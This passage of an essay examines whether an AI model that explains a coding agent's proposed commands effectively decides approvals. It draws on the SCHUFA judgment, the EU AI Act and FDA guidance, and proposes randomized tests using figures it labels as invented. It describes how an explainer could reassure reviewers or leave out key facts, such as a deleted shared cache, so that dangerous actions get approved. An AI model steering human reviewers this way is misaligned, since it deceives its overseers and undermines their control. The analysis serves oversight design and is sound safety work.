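Even if fixed code controls the queue, the buttons and the rules, a reviewer can read a risk label as a verdict. Removing the label doesn't fully solve this, because a description can also imply a verdict, as the word "safely" does in "Safely removes generated files". A program could reject explanations that contain words like "safe", but a model can reassure reviewers in many other ways.

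An explanation that omits something is harder to resist than a label. A reviewer who distrusts a green label can read the command and refuse it, but "Deletes build output to free disk space" gives no sign that anything is missing. The log won't show a problem either, because the reviewer's decision matched the explanation.

An explainer with no control over the approval gate can still omit information. Comparing its explanation with a rendering produced by fixed code can reveal a missing path, but not a missing fact that the code doesn't have.

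### A credit score that only informed

Courts and regulators have had to distinguish advice from decisions for credit scores and medical software. Their rules mostly don't apply to a coding agent's approval prompts, but they offer three ways to make the distinction.

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay loans and sends the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, she asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and delete the entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The same defence could be made for a language model that explains an agent's proposed action but has no say in approving it.

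Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to determine whether SCHUFA's score was one. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the article applies if three conditions hold:

- There is a decision. The court read this term broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
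- The decision rests solely on automated processing, which was common ground for SCHUFA's calculation.
- It has legal effects on the person or affects them similarly significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The court concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit. The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless the person's contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. According to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to assess whether German law provided a valid exception.

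The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker. The bank couldn't explain the score either, because it generally doesn't have that information. Something similar could happen after the cleanup command deletes a colleague's files. The developer would blame the explanation, which mentioned only build output, and the explainer's vendor would blame the developer for clicking Allow.

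The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders used it (commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023). By that reasoning, the same explainer could be advice for a developer who reads the command and a decision for someone who can't read it.

The judgment is only an analogy here, because Article 22 covers decisions about people, and deleting a cache isn't normally a decision about a person. The kind of evidence used in the judgment would also be harder to interpret at an approval prompt. A bank's refusals are informative because banks also grant loans, but Claude Code users approve 97% of all prompts. If reviewers approve 97% of the actions that an explainer describes as harmless, they might have approved the same share without the explainer.

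### The power to disregard

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is about what overseers are able to do, not how often they follow the system. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must, among other things, be able to

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and interpret its output correctly;
- "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
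- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system in a safe state.

The act therefore treats advice as a risk even when a person decides. But a notice under each explanation, such as "This text may be wrong", might do much to make reviewers aware of automation bias without changing what they do. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions don't prevent automation bias. Reviewers would also soon stop reading a notice that never changes.

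A useful requirement for an approval prompt is that the reviewer can disregard the explainer's output. Refusing and approving should take the same effort, whatever the explainer wrote. If a reviewer has to type a reason for refusing a "low-risk" command but can approve it with one click, disagreeing with the model takes more effort than agreeing. A stop button also needs careful design, because stopping `rm` halfway leaves a directory half deleted.

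These requirements don't apply yet. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. A system on the market before its date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

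Most coding agents probably fall outside both groups. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of Annex III fields. An agent that frees disk space on a laptop doesn't obviously belong to any of these fields or form part of a regulated product.

However, an agent's purpose matters more than the tool it uses. If the same agent ran scripts that ranked job applicants, it could be high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act*. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* adds that splitting a system into modules doesn't avoid the classification. It also describes a narrow exception for systems that don't materially affect decisions. To use that exception for an explainer, a developer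 would have to document that the explainer has little influence on decisions. Showing that it can't approve or reject actions itself might not be enough.

### Checking the basis of a recommendation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to distinguish software that informs a doctor from software that it should regulate as a medical device. Its current guidance is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the version issued on 29 January 2026, which replaced one from 6 January. The guidance is non-binding, but it interprets a statute under which software that meets all four of its criteria is not a device.

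Two of the criteria concern advice. Under Criterion 3, software may give a health care professional information or options, including a ranked list, but not a specific directive. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce this against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Under Criterion 4, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

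The FDA recommends telling the professional which inputs the software used, how it works, and how it performed in validation studies. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted data. It should present the most relevant information first, with more detail available, to avoid overloading the professional.

A rendering of the cleanup command, followed by a note on what the explainer hasn't checked, would cover much of this. Adding the validation results would be more unusual, but a reviewer who knew that the explainer had left out a side effect in, say, one test in ten would have a reason to read the command.

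Software for urgent decisions fails Criterion 4, because the professional probably won't have time to check its advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved this limit from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4 but still hasn't specified which decisions are time-critical. Deleting a cache is rarely urgent, but a designer can make the decision urgent by using a prompt that expires after 30 seconds.

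The FDA's approach depends on a reader who can check the basis for a recommendation. According to Innolitics' transcript, software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers counts as a device, however well it explains them. Someone who can't read shell commands is in a similar position to a patient, because they can see the exact command an explanation is based on but can't review it. These users also most need an explainer. By analogy, a designer who builds one for them should test it as strictly as a model that approves actions itself.

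The line between informing and directing may not be sharp. An FDA discussion paper issued in August 2026 sorts generative AI into four levels: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under supervision, and fully autonomous (FDA Law Blog, *Regulating a Moving Target*). According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA thinks the first two levels may form a continuum, and that a conversation may become more directive as it goes on. A language model that answers a reviewer's questions about an agent's action could drift the same way, from describing a cache to telling the reviewer that it's fine to delete.

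### The tests applied to an approval prompt

| Source | Question for an approval prompt | Evidence a designer would need | Problem it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA judgment | Do reviewers' answers depend strongly on the explanation? | Records of reviewers' answers alongside the explanations they saw | A rarely followed explanation that causes serious harm when followed |
| Article 14 | Can reviewers understand, doubt and override it? | The design of the prompt, and the reviewers' training | Reviewers who could refuse but never do |
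| FDA guidance | Can reviewers check its basis in the time they have? | The exact action, the explainer's inputs and known gaps, and usability tests | Reviewers who could check but don't |

These tests could lead to different conclusions about Codex's discontinued explainer. Users could always refuse, which fits one of Article 14's requirements. The full command appeared below the summary, so experienced developers could usually do the checking the FDA recommends, but other users often couldn't. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the answer would depend on how users responded to the red and green labels, and OpenAI published no figures on that.

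Designers can work on meeting Article 14 and the FDA guidance before anyone uses the product, but both are largely about what a reviewer could do. Only the SCHUFA approach would detect the problem when reviewers answer a well-designed prompt by reading only the label, so it is the best guide to whether advice has become the decision. Applying it takes better evidence than a log, however, because a log can't show whether reviewers who refuse nearly everything the explainer warns about are obeying it or seeing the same danger in the command.

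### Swapping the explanation

An experiment can separate these possibilities by showing different reviewers the same action with different explanations, assigned at random. The explanation's influence is the gap

G = P(approve | reassuring text) − P(approve | warning text)

If G is 0, the text does not affect reviewers' decisions. If G is 1, they approve whenever the text is reassuring and refuse whenever it is a warning.

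For the cleanup command, one group could see "Deletes build output to free disk space" and the other "Deletes a shared cache outside the project". Suppose 80 of 100 people approve after the reassuring text and 20 of 100 after the warning. G is then 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, with a margin of error of about 0.11 if everyone answers independently. These numbers and all those below are invented.

The warning here is true and important, so people should change their minds when they learn about the cache, and a gap of 0.60 is no cause for alarm. A gap near zero would suggest that nobody reads the text, or that everyone has already found the cache in the command. The experiment therefore also needs safe commands with false warnings. If reviewers refuse `rm -rf ./build` because the text mentions a shared cache that isn't in the command, they are relying on the text without checking it.

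Whether a large gap is good depends on how often the explainer warns about the right actions. Let w_d be the share of dangerous actions that get a warning and w_s the share of safe actions that do. Let a_d and a_s be the approval rates for dangerous and safe actions when the text is reassuring. If G is the same for both kinds of action, reviewers approve a_d − G·w_d of the dangerous actions and a_s − G·w_s of the safe ones. The difference between these rates is

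(a_s − a_d) + G(w_d − w_s)

The first term is how well reviewers tell the actions apart when the text is equally reassuring about both. The second term is the explainer's contribution, which equals its own ability to tell the actions apart multiplied by its influence.

In this example, reviewers who rely on the text have G = 0.60, a_d = 0.80 and a_s = 0.95, while reviewers who mostly check the command have G = 0.10, a_d = 0.65 and a_s = 0.92. A discerning explainer warns about 90% of dangerous actions and 5% of safe ones, while an undiscerning one warns about 10% of each.

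| Reviewers | Explainer | Dangerous actions approved | Safe actions approved | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean on the text | Discerning | 26% | 92% | 66 |
| Lean on the text | Undiscerning | 74% | 89% | 15 |
| Check the command | Discerning | 56% | 91.5% | 35.5 |
| Check the command | Undiscerning | 64% | 91% | 27 |

When the explainer is discerning, reviewers who rely on its text get the best results in the table. The explainer accounts for 51 of the 66 points, so it makes most of the distinction between safe and dangerous actions, and the reviewers mainly follow it. When the explainer is undiscerning, reviewers who rely on its text get the worst results. Its warnings are no more common on dangerous actions than on safe ones, so they add nothing to the difference, and most dangerous actions come with reassuring text that these reviewers believe.

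The gap G measures the explainer's power, while w_d − w_s measures whether that power is warranted, so a team needs both numbers. If G is large, the team should treat the explainer as an approving model, whatever the code looks like, and measure its error rate on dangerous actions. It should repeat that test whenever the model or its instructions change, because an update can make the explainer undiscerning while reviewers continue to trust it.

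As with planted prompts, the program should block the action whatever reviewers answer. Each reviewer should see a given command only once, since a second, contradictory explanation would reveal the test. False warnings might also lead reviewers to ignore real ones, which is a reason to use a test environment and explain the experiment afterwards.

A group that sees no explanation would show whether the gap comes mainly from reassurance or from warnings. If 75% of people approve the cleanup command without an explanation, a reassuring sentence that raises this to 80% does little harm, and most of the explainer's influence comes from its warnings. If only 30% do, the same sentence leads half of all reviewers to approve deleting a directory that it never mentioned.
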